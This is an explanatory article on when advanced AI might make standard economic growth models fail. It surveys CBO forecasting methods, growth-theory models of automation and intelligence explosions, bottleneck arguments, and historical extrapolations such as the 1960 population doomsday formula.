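# When AI would break ordinary economic models, and how far ahead that can be forecast

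## What it means for an economic model to fail

Governments, central banks and pension funds rely on economic forecasts that reach decades ahead. Almost all of these forecasts assume that the richest economies will keep growing at a steady pace, and that workers and the owners of capital will keep splitting income in roughly steady proportions, as they have since industrialisation. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might end these patterns. If machines could do most of the work people now do, including the research that leads to better machines, growth could speed up until the forecasters' equations no longer fitted the economy. The threshold date is when ordinary economic models would stop giving usable forecasts because of AI. Economists disagree about whether that date will ever come, and about how much anyone could predict about the economy after it.

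The idea is older than the economic work on it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching a "singularity", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and compresses years of progress into months. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the singularity to smarter-than-human minds, whose actions people could not foresee.

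### How an ordinary forecast is made

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress, publishes the workings of its models. In the account that CBO (2021) gives of its Policy Growth Model, one equation produces the growth of potential output, the most that the economy can sustainably make:

growth of output = growth of productivity + (1 − α) × growth of hours worked + α × growth of capital

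Capital here includes housing as well as business equipment and buildings. The symbol α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and CBO takes it from historical averages. If α is one third, 3% more capital adds 1% to output and 3% more hours add 2%. Productivity is a residual, the output growth that hours and capital don't explain, and economists usually attribute it to technology.

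CBO projected productivity growth of 0.8% a year from 2021 to 2051, which gave annual growth of 1.8% in gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of the economy). It also ran a slow case, in which productivity grew 0.5% a year and GDP 1.3%, and a fast case, in which productivity grew 1.1% and GDP 2.2%. GDP growth differs by less than one percentage point between these two cases, yet federal debt in 2051 is 252% of GDP in the slow case and 156% in the fast one. CBO did not consider larger differences in growth.

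The productivity figure affects the forecast most, and it comes from outside the model. CBO (2025) calls its framework for potential output a Solow-type growth model. In such models, if the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so only better technology can keep growth going. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, reviewed papers that project world output to 2100. It found that most of them had technology advance at a constant rate and took the size of the labour force from other sources, often United Nations projections. The steady growth in these projections therefore follows from what the forecasters assumed.

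There are good grounds for building steady growth into an economic model. Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015) shows that output per person in the United States rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, an average of about 2% a year. Growth stayed between 1.7% and 2.6% in every sub-period Jones tabulates, although those years included the arrival of electrification, the car, antibiotics and the computer. The 2% trend did not change even though, by Jones's comparison, a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats that comparison.

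Income shares have been similarly stable. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several regularities of industrial growth, which the Federal Reserve reproduces: labour and capital each receive a roughly constant share of income, the capital stock keeps pace with output, and the rate of return on investment stays about the same. These "Kaldor facts" justify treating α as a constant in forecasts.

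The official forecast already includes a small adjustment for AI. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential GDP will grow 2.1% a year to 2030 and 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. CBO (2026) names wider use of generative AI as one reason for faster productivity growth. Fortune (2026) reports that projected output in 2036 is 1% higher than it would be without AI, which is about a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year over ten years.

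### The difference in pace

Explosive growth means world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Open Philanthropy uses this threshold in its report on whether such growth could happen by 2100.

An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles in 35 years and is 22% larger after a decade. At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years and reaches nearly fourteen times its original size after a decade. American living standards rose seventeenfold between 1870 and 2014, a rise that would take about eleven years if income per person grew at 30%. Growth was much slower before then. Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States show income per person roughly doubling between the year 1 and 1820. The main reason to take seriously the possibility that 2% growth could end is that it began recently.

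### Three kinds of failure

A model can produce a wrong forecast without failing. Output per person in the United States fell by nearly 20% in four years of the Great Depression, which nobody would have predicted by extrapolating the trend. By 1939, as Jones notes, output was already passing its earlier peak. Sustained growth followed, so economists could keep using the same growth models.

A structural break, which is a lasting change in the relationships a model was estimated on, does more harm because the old parameters become misleading. The best-known account of how this happens is the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adapt their behaviour to the policies they live under, so estimates made under one policy cannot predict behaviour under another. Suppose a government has several times sent households a one-off tax rebate of $1,000, and each time they spent $200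 and saved the rest. An economist concludes that households spend 20 cents of each rebate dollar. The government then promises the same rebate every year for life, and households start to treat it as ordinary income and spend nearly all of it. The 20-cent estimate, though correct for the earlier rebates, is useless for predicting spending under the new policy.

Lucas was writing about government policy, but a technology that changes what people expect to earn raises the same problem. In CBO's model, a 1% rise in the after-tax interest rate raises the private saving rate by 0.2%. That estimate applies to a country where most people live on wages and expect to go on doing so. No one has observed how a whole country saves when it expects its wages to disappear. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, points out that saving could move either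 way as automation pushed interest rates up, partly because income would shift from wage earners, who save less, to owners of capital, who save more.

The assumption that capital's share of income stays fixed is even more likely to fail. Trammell and Korinek work through an economy in which machines can replace workers and only land remains in fixed supply, earning 5% of income. Capital's share then rises from 33% to 95%. Long-run growth in this model equals the rate of technical progress divided by one minus capital's share, so technical progress of 1% a year would yield annual growth of about 1.5% before automation and 20% after it. A forecaster who used the right equation but kept the old share would underestimate growth after automation by a factor of about thirteen.

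A model can also fail by predicting too much growth. In Open Philanthropy's account, growth accelerated for thousands of years because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. This ended the feedback loop, and growth settled at a steady rate. A model fitted to the earlier centuries would have wrongly projected that growth would keep accelerating.

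In principle, economists can repair a model after a structural break by estimating it again on new data. But collecting that data takes years, and if the economy grew 30% a year, it would reach nearly fourteen times its initial size over ten annual observations.

The other two failures are harder to repair. In one, the model's equations predict infinite output by a finite date. For example, if each doubling of output takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Theorists usually treat the date of this finite-time singularity as the point where the model breaks, since no real economy produces an infinite amount. In the other, the equations still work, but the quantity they track loses its meaning, as GDP might if the goods people cared about most were free or had not existed a year earlier.

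### Several thresholds, several dates

Forecasters usually ask when AI will cross one of several more definite thresholds they have set, and seldom ask directly when economic models will fail.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky set out this definition for Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and added more concrete tests because it left so much to judgement. AI would very likely qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drove such a transition, or if it could do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016. Luke Muehlhauser later explained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered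 the phrase imagined something far too small. The industrial revolution changed the six measures of human welfare and power that he charted much more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

Other writers define transformative AI differently. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, meant AI that makes world output grow by 20% to 30% a year. Trammell and Korinek mean AI that lets capital replace labour well enough to drive growth on its own. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* ties the term to observed economic impact. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions and calls all of them somewhat ambiguous. The choice of definition affects forecast dates, because years might pass between AI systems being able to do what Karnofsky's tests require and the economy growing as fast as Cotra's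 definition requires.

Forecasters also watch for the full automation of research, since research is where machines could begin to improve machines. It need not coincide with explosive growth, and in theory either could come first. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because robots could build factories and more robots even if humans still did the research. The effect of automating research alone is less certain. Growth may accelerate, or it may stay bounded if constraints on the research process persist.

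Bottlenecks explain much of the gap between dates. A bottleneck is a task that is hard to automate and limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. The Gradient's essay gives the example of an economy that makes only think-pieces and buildings. If AI speeds up writing a hundredfold but leaves construction unchanged, the economy may only double, because think-pieces can't substitute for buildings. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but expects such "weak links" to delay the large gains. In one of his illustrative calculations, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. If that gain arrived over ten years, it would add less than two percentage points a year to growth, so AI would have passed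 some of the capability thresholds without bringing explosive growth close.

The delay could be very long. In a draft by Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, AI produces explosive growth after 75 years, according to a February summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026). However, Jones and Tonetti (2026) label their March version, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

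Ordinary models might also fail well before growth reaches any of these thresholds. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Real growth of 10% a year would be only a third of the explosive rate, but it would invalidate the agency's budget projections.

### The threshold date and the forecast horizon

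The forecast horizon is how far ahead forecasts still do better than a simple baseline, such as the guess that growth will equal its long-run average. It is a length of time, while the threshold is the date when a model breaks, and forecasters could know one without knowing the other.

Suppose a parliament passes a law that abolishes the national currency on 1 January 2030. Everyone now knows the exact threshold date for models of that currency's exchange rate. But they can't tell from the law how many months ahead those models forecast more accurately than the simple rule that the rate will stay where it is. To find that out, someone has to score old forecasts against what happened.

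Suppose that, over a long record, growth forecasts were more accurate than the long-run average up to two years ahead but no further. The forecast horizon is then two years, whether AI breaks the underlying model in 2030, in 2090, or never.

A short forecast horizon also doesn't show that a model has broken. CBO projects potential growth of 1.8% a year for the early 2030s. If a constant guess of 2% turns out to be just as accurate, those years lie beyond CBO's forecast horizon, even though nothing in the economy has changed. The horizon is short because a steady economy makes the baseline hard to beat. After a break, the baseline could become very easy to beat, because anyone with even a rough grasp of the new growth rate would forecast better than the old average. The forecast horizon might therefore lengthen when the old models stopped working.

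## What growth theory says about the breaking point

Economists use growth models to work out what would end steady growth and, once they fill in the numbers, how long that would take. AI could end it by automating the production of goods and services, or by automating the research that makes machines better. In these models, automated production can make the growth rate rise without limit while output stays finite at every date, whereas automated research can make output infinite at a specific date.

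### When machines replace workers

The most important parameter in the production models is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as machines, can replace another, such as labour. Suppose labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to machines. If the elasticity is 1, firms use about 10% more machines per worker, and workers and machine owners keep the same shares of income. If it is above 1, firms increase machines per worker by more than that, and the owners' share rises. If it is below 1, they increase machines per worker by less, so the workers' share rises as machines become plentiful.

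Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a simple growth model around this number. Its two inputs are labour, which grows slowly if at all, and information capital such as computers and software, which gets more productive at a fast, constant rate. Households save a fixed share of output, and their savings buy more capital. Growth then follows this equation:

growth of output = α × (growth of capital's productivity + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

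Here α is capital's share of income, as in CBO's equation, but it can change. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the share doesn't change and growth settles at a constant rate, as ordinary forecasts assume. If the elasticity is below 1, the share shrinks towards zero and output eventually grows no faster than the workforce, however much computers improve.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, capital's share of income climbs towards 100%. Output then depends almost entirely on machines, and part of that output is saved and invested in more machines. Each unit of capital also produces more every year, so a constant saving rate expands the capital stock by an ever larger percentage, and the growth rate keeps rising.

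How long this takes depends on how far the elasticity is above 1. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, in which growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. If capital starts with a third of income, the standard formula implies that effective capital per worker (machines, adjusted for quality) must rise about 33,000-fold before capital's share reaches 80%. With an elasticity of 0.8, the same rise would cut capital's share to less than 4%.

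In Nordhaus's simulation, capital's productivity improves by 10% a year, the workforce stays constant, and growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing 200% a year. Almost all income goes to capital by then, but output is so large that workers' tiny share is still a large amount. Output remains finite throughout, so Nordhaus had to choose a cut-off for the singularity, which he set at growth above 20% a year. His tests on US data suggested that it was not near.

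Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than 1. With today's values, Nordhaus's equations therefore don't produce an acceleration in growth. AI would first have to raise the elasticity above 1, which would be a structural break.

In the extreme case, a machine can do anything a worker can do, and growth depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. If a machine's yearly output is worth half as much as a new machine, and the economy reinvests 40% of its output, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year before wear and tear. This growth needs no new inventions. If the machines also keep improving, the growth rate rises.

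In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how little AI workers would have to cost for an economy that invests in them to grow by more than 30% a year, assuming no technical progress. If the economy saves 20% of its output, an AI system that replaces one average worker must cost no more than about $15,000. They estimated that such a system would actually cost about $15,000 too, based on hardware prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. The second estimate depends on the large assumption that AI software will become as efficient as the brain.

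In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, steady growth eventually leads firms to build robots that can do everything a worker does, even if the robots stay expensive, as long as they can be built at some price. Growth then stops being steady. Firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds a certain fraction of a robot's price, which is half if capital earns a third of income. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States ($70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers) give about $424,000 of capital per worker, so a robot would be worth building at any price below about $850,000. At ten times that price, firms would start building robots after about 116 years if capital per worker grew by 2% a year.

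Firms automate particular tasks more often than whole workers. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI this way, as the latest stage in a long history of automation. In their model, growth can stay limited even when machines do nearly everything, because the remaining tasks are essential and improve slowly. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and his coauthors found that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

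Later work by Benjamin Jones and X. Liu, which Jones and Tonetti also describe, helps explain why capital's and labor's shares of income have stayed fairly stable through two centuries of automation. Automating a new task raises capital's share. But as machines improve, the tasks they already do get cheaper and take up less of total spending, which lowers capital's share. The two effects can balance while people still do many of the tasks.

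### When machines do the research

Economists usually model research with an idea production function, an equation that links progress to research effort. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take theirs from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan and colleagues:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. λ is the return to extra effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

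Human researchers produce steady growth in this model. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of E^λ / A^β, which stays constant only if software quality (A) grows λ/β times as fast as research effort (E). Economists call λ/β the returns parameter, r. If r is 1.4, a research workforce that grew by 5% a year could keep software improving by 7% a year.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

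dA/dt = c × A^(1+e), where e = λ − β

Here c is a constant, and e is positive exactly when r is above 1. A 1% improvement in software supplies 1% more research effort, which can support a further improvement of r%. Each round of improvement is therefore larger than the last if r is above 1, and smaller if r is below 1.

When e is positive, the equation also gives a date. The growth rate of software, g, equals c × A^e. Since A grows at rate g, A^e grows at rate e × g, and therefore dg/dt = e × g². It follows that 1/g falls by exactly e in every unit of time. If the initial growth rate is g₀, then 1/g starts at 1/g₀ and reaches zero, which means infinite growth, at

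T = 1 / (e × g₀)

Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give e = 0.39. They start with software quality doubling every 4.5 months, a growth rate g of 0.154 a month. This means 1/g starts at 6.49 months, falls by 0.39 each month, and reaches zero after about 16.7 months.

Most of the improvement comes near the end of that time. After a year, software is about 26 times better than at the start, compared with about 6 times if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months. After 16 months it is roughly 4,100 times better and doubling about every five days, and it reaches infinity less than three weeks later.

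The date recedes quickly as e approaches zero. The table keeps the same initial growth rate and sets β at 1.01.

| e | r | Time from full automation to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 1.4 years |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 5.4 years |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 10.8 years |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 54 years |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 541 years |
| 0 | 1 | never |

Someone who measured r as 1.10 when it was really 1.01 would predict the infinity almost fifty years too early. If r is exactly 1, there is no infinity, but software still doubles every 4.5 months, which might be disruptive on its own. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

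The λ estimate of 1.40 is somewhat doubtful. It means that doubling research effort multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, e would be slightly negative and the model would have no singularity. Li and colleagues use the numbers only as an illustration and warn against reading their dates as forecasts. The time to the singularity is also measured from when AI has taken over all the research, and the equation doesn't predict when that will happen.

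### What the infinity means

Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where their model breaks down. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects infinite capability to arrive. He compares the equation to models in physics, where a singularity shows that some effect missing from the model must take over before that point. One such effect might be an upper limit on how capable an AI system can be.

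A model like this can still be useful. Exponential growth describes the early spread of many things that later level off, and Ord thinks the faster curve could also fit one stretch of AI progress well. That stretch might be short and still cover a huge range of capability. The equation could therefore hold until T at the latest. Ordinary economic forecasts might fail well before T, or they might still work after it if software stopped improving before it had changed much else.

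Ord also argues that the singularity depends heavily on the choice of equation. If the pace of progress is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. But if dA/dt equals A × log(A), A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. He sees no good reason to rule out equations like this.

His more physical objection concerns the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. A new AI system must be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next one. If each cycle took at least three months, for example, there could be at most four a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

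Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the versions of their model with delayed feedback, where any fixed delay prevents the singularity. If r were 1.39, the number of digits in A would eventually grow by about 39% per cycle. That is so fast that preventing the singularity makes the economy no easier to forecast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a related model in which the length of the development cycle also limits the acceleration, and rising research difficulty can later end it.

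The step from software efficiency to research effort is also questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that if enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI gets out of each unit of computing on those tasks. A more efficient system that still can't do the hardest tasks may just produce more of the easy research.

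Ord agrees that the usual equation describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence. He thinks the equation might therefore understate what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. The two objections imply opposite errors in the equation, and neither side has settled how many ordinary researchers it takes to replace an exceptional one.

### From software to the whole economy

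Software could improve enormously without changing the growth rate of world output much. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links software progress to output growth through a model with a network of research sectors, where research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Ideas get harder to find in this model, as they do in the software equation.

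Two feedback loops work against diminishing returns to research. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector speeds up progress in others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output provides more income to spend on research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

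Sectors may grow explosively together even if none could alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips leads to a further 0.7% improvement in the same sector and 0.4% in the other. Improvements in either sector alone would fade, because each round would be only 0.7 times as large as the last. But if both sectors start with a 1% improvement, each improves by 1.1% in the next round, and the rounds keep growing.

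The economic loop can be just as important, as a calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu shows. They use an estimate that, across the US economy, a 1% rise in research spending eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%. That feedback alone is far too weak to cause explosive growth. But higher output also pays for more capital, and in today's economy, 1% more capital adds about a third of a percent to output. Together, the two effects add about 0.65% to output for every 1% of extra output, so growth still isn't explosive.

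If AI could replace workers, investment could expand the workforce as well as the machinery. A 1% increase in both should then raise output by about 1%. Adding the 0.32% from research brings the total to about 1.3%, and growth accelerates because the total is more than 1%. This would happen as long as a 1% increase in machines and AI workers together raised output by more than 0.68%, so growth would accelerate even with fairly strong diminishing returns in production.

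Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years when AI fully automates software research and a surprisingly small share, 5%, of the work in other sectors. The simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, so it can't be used to forecast when that will happen.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. The figure is about 65% for the chip technology loop and about 80% for the chip production loop. These are rough judgements, based partly on then-unpublished mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they don't independently confirm the simulation.

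### Bottlenecks and the speed of automation

Jones and Tonetti reach much later dates, mainly because they assume that one task can't easily replace another. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the tasks that machines can't yet do limit total output.

The table shows how tight this limit can be in a hypothetical economy with many equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of one half between them. Machines take over some of the tasks and do them 10 or 1,000 times as productively as before, while people continue to do the rest. The figures are output as a multiple of its starting level.

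| Share of tasks automated | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 1,000 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

At 50% automation, another hundredfold improvement in the machines adds almost nothing, but automating the last 1% of tasks removes the ceiling. The example assumes that workers stay in their original tasks. If the workers displaced from 90% of the tasks all moved into the remaining 10%, there would still be a ceiling, but it would rise from 10 to 100.

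Jones argues that growth accelerates only once machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. He notes that computers can invert a matrix extremely quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

He and Tonetti used the past to estimate how fast this might happen. Firms in their model hand a task to machines when machines and workers cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. They estimate that, task by task, the productivity of capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. They also estimate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. To measure which tasks firms had automated, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic.

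In the model's projections, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth speeds up in both scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation across US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060.

Even the fast scenario would break ordinary forecasts long before 2060. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. This is less than half the rate that counts as explosive, but far outside anything CBO plans for. This scenario therefore probably crosses the threshold at least twenty years before the singularity.

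The paper's dates have also changed between drafts, so any single year from it deserves little weight. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cited an earlier version in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but find that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The table shows why that could be true. Output can at most double with half of the tasks automated, quadruple with three quarters automated, and rise eightfold with seven eighths automated. The ceiling doubles each time the share of tasks left to people halves. If machines were practically free and the number of workers stayed constant, output could grow by 30% a year for as long as that share shrank by about 23% a year.

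Growth could also be very fast for a while without full automation. In the table, automating 90% of tasks with machines 1,000 times as productive raises output 9.9-fold. Growth would be less than 5% a year if this took fifty years, about 26% a year if it took ten, and well above the explosive rate if it took five. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that rapid automation could produce a surge in output, even if the surge didn't last.

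Jones and Davidson disagree more about how quickly machines will get past bottlenecks than about whether bottlenecks exist. Jones and Tonetti base their fastest case on the computer industry. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will automate work sooner than in that case and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Growth models can turn an assumed speed of automation into a date, but the speed has to come from evidence about AI.

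### The remaining objections

Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting how companies develop and use AI. But countries would probably have to coordinate for a long time and control many separate developers, while the cost of training AI kept falling and the rewards for ignoring the restrictions were huge.

Another objection is that if machines need a physical input that can't expand and has no good substitute, that input will eventually halt growth, whatever AI can do. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is close. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, a share that isn't noticeably rising, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious. They list land and energy among the inputs that might be hard to increase quickly, though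 they complain that people who make this objection rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow.

People might also keep paying for work done by humans. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as possible examples. This would matter a great deal for wages, but it would restrain total growth only if such services came to make up most of what people bought and consumers refused nearly all machine-made alternatives. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that people who rely on this objection haven't fully imagined AI that can flexibly replace human workers.

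Economies also keep creating new tasks, and people may be better at these than machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model in which automation and the creation of tasks happen together. Nordhaus thinks this model describes past technology well but doesn't account for superintelligent machines automating tasks themselves. Such machines might automate new tasks faster than anyone could invent them.

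Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine counterarguments and found none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They have little confidence in this estimate, partly because it relies on economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

Tom Davidson had covered much of the same ground in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He considered the objections that 30% growth was far above any on record, that no part of the economy showed signs of it, and that models with infinite output were implausible. He found some of these objections partly convincing, and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrived.

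Davidson also found that theorists have trouble explaining steady growth. In most models of technical progress, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. Growth explodes if the parameter is slightly higher and dies away if it is slightly lower. The explanation he found most convincing was that the number of researchers had grown fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If that is right, growth in income per person will slow if population growth slows this century, as the United Nations projects. Davidson therefore thought that stagnation, which would end the 2% trend even without AI, was as plausible as explosive growth.

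## Dates extrapolated from long-run history

Growth models give a date only after someone has assumed how fast AI will automate work. Other researchers have estimated a date by fitting a curve to centuries of population or output data and extending it forward. The best-known of these dates comes from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois, who calculated in 1960 that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. In October 2026, a month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite.

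Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of Friday the 13th as a joke. But the curve behind the date fitted the past very well, and the way it failed is useful for judging later attempts.

### The population formula

In exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year, however large it is. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might survive better and grow by a higher percentage. They fitted a curve with this property to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

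population = 179 billion / (years left until 13 November 2026)^0.99

In this formula, the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. The table compares the formula with recent United Nations estimates. The growth rates are yearly averages over the previous ten years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth in formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
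| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

Anyone who checked only the number of people would have trusted the formula for more than thirty years. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and it was. Population was even slightly ahead in 1994, about halfway to the date, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

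An observer comparing growth rates could have seen the formula fail by 1990 at the latest, while the total population still seemed to fit it. The formula requires the growth rate to rise every year, but Roodman notes that actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. During the 1980s the population grew 1.8% a year, when the formula required 2.4%.

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of error of 5.5 years. That margin reflects how far the old estimates scatter around the curve, but not the chance that the curve is the wrong one, and rather different curves fit nearly as well. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula, shows that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent rises from 0.99 to 1.17.

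The formula failed because people started having fewer children. United Nations figures cited in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) show that women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Following the economist Oded Galor, Roodman explains that as technology advanced, skills became more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Higher output then paid for schooling and a better standard of living instead of faster population growth.

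### People as the source of ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer, building on a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, gave an economic explanation of why population growth had accelerated. New ideas come from people, and everyone can use an idea once one person has had it, so twice as many people should improve technology about twice as fast.

For most of history, better technology didn't make people richer for long. When harvests improved, more children survived, and the population grew until income per person fell back to subsistence. How much it grew depended on how much output per person fell as more people shared the same land. If 3% more people reduced output per person by 1%, a 1% improvement in technology could feed 3% more people.

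Putting these steps together gives Kremer's result:

growth of technology = g × population

growth of population = 3 × growth of technology = 3g × population

Here g is a constant, and the 3 comes from the example. The growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, which is almost exactly what von Foerster's group had assumed. Kremer tested the idea on a population series going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated that growth rose with population to the power of 1.03 or 1.22, depending on the specification.

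Kremer's model therefore explains both why the 1960 formula fitted so well and why it stopped working once richer families had fewer children.

However, whether the predicted population becomes infinite depends on the choice of equation, and Ord found a similar dependence for AI research. In Lee's version, population and technology also speed each other up, but neither ever becomes infinite. Roodman notes that Kremer's reformulation brought the singularity back.

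### A sequence of growth modes

Kremer's model describes one continuous acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) instead divides history into long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Hanson fitted three of these "growth modes" to estimates of world output since 2 million BC.

| Growth mode | When it became dominant | Time for output to double |
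|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |

Output doubled about 240 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 150 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode of growth speeds up by a similar factor, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, the economy would grow nearly 70-million-fold in a year, so forecasts from today's models would be badly wrong within a month or two.

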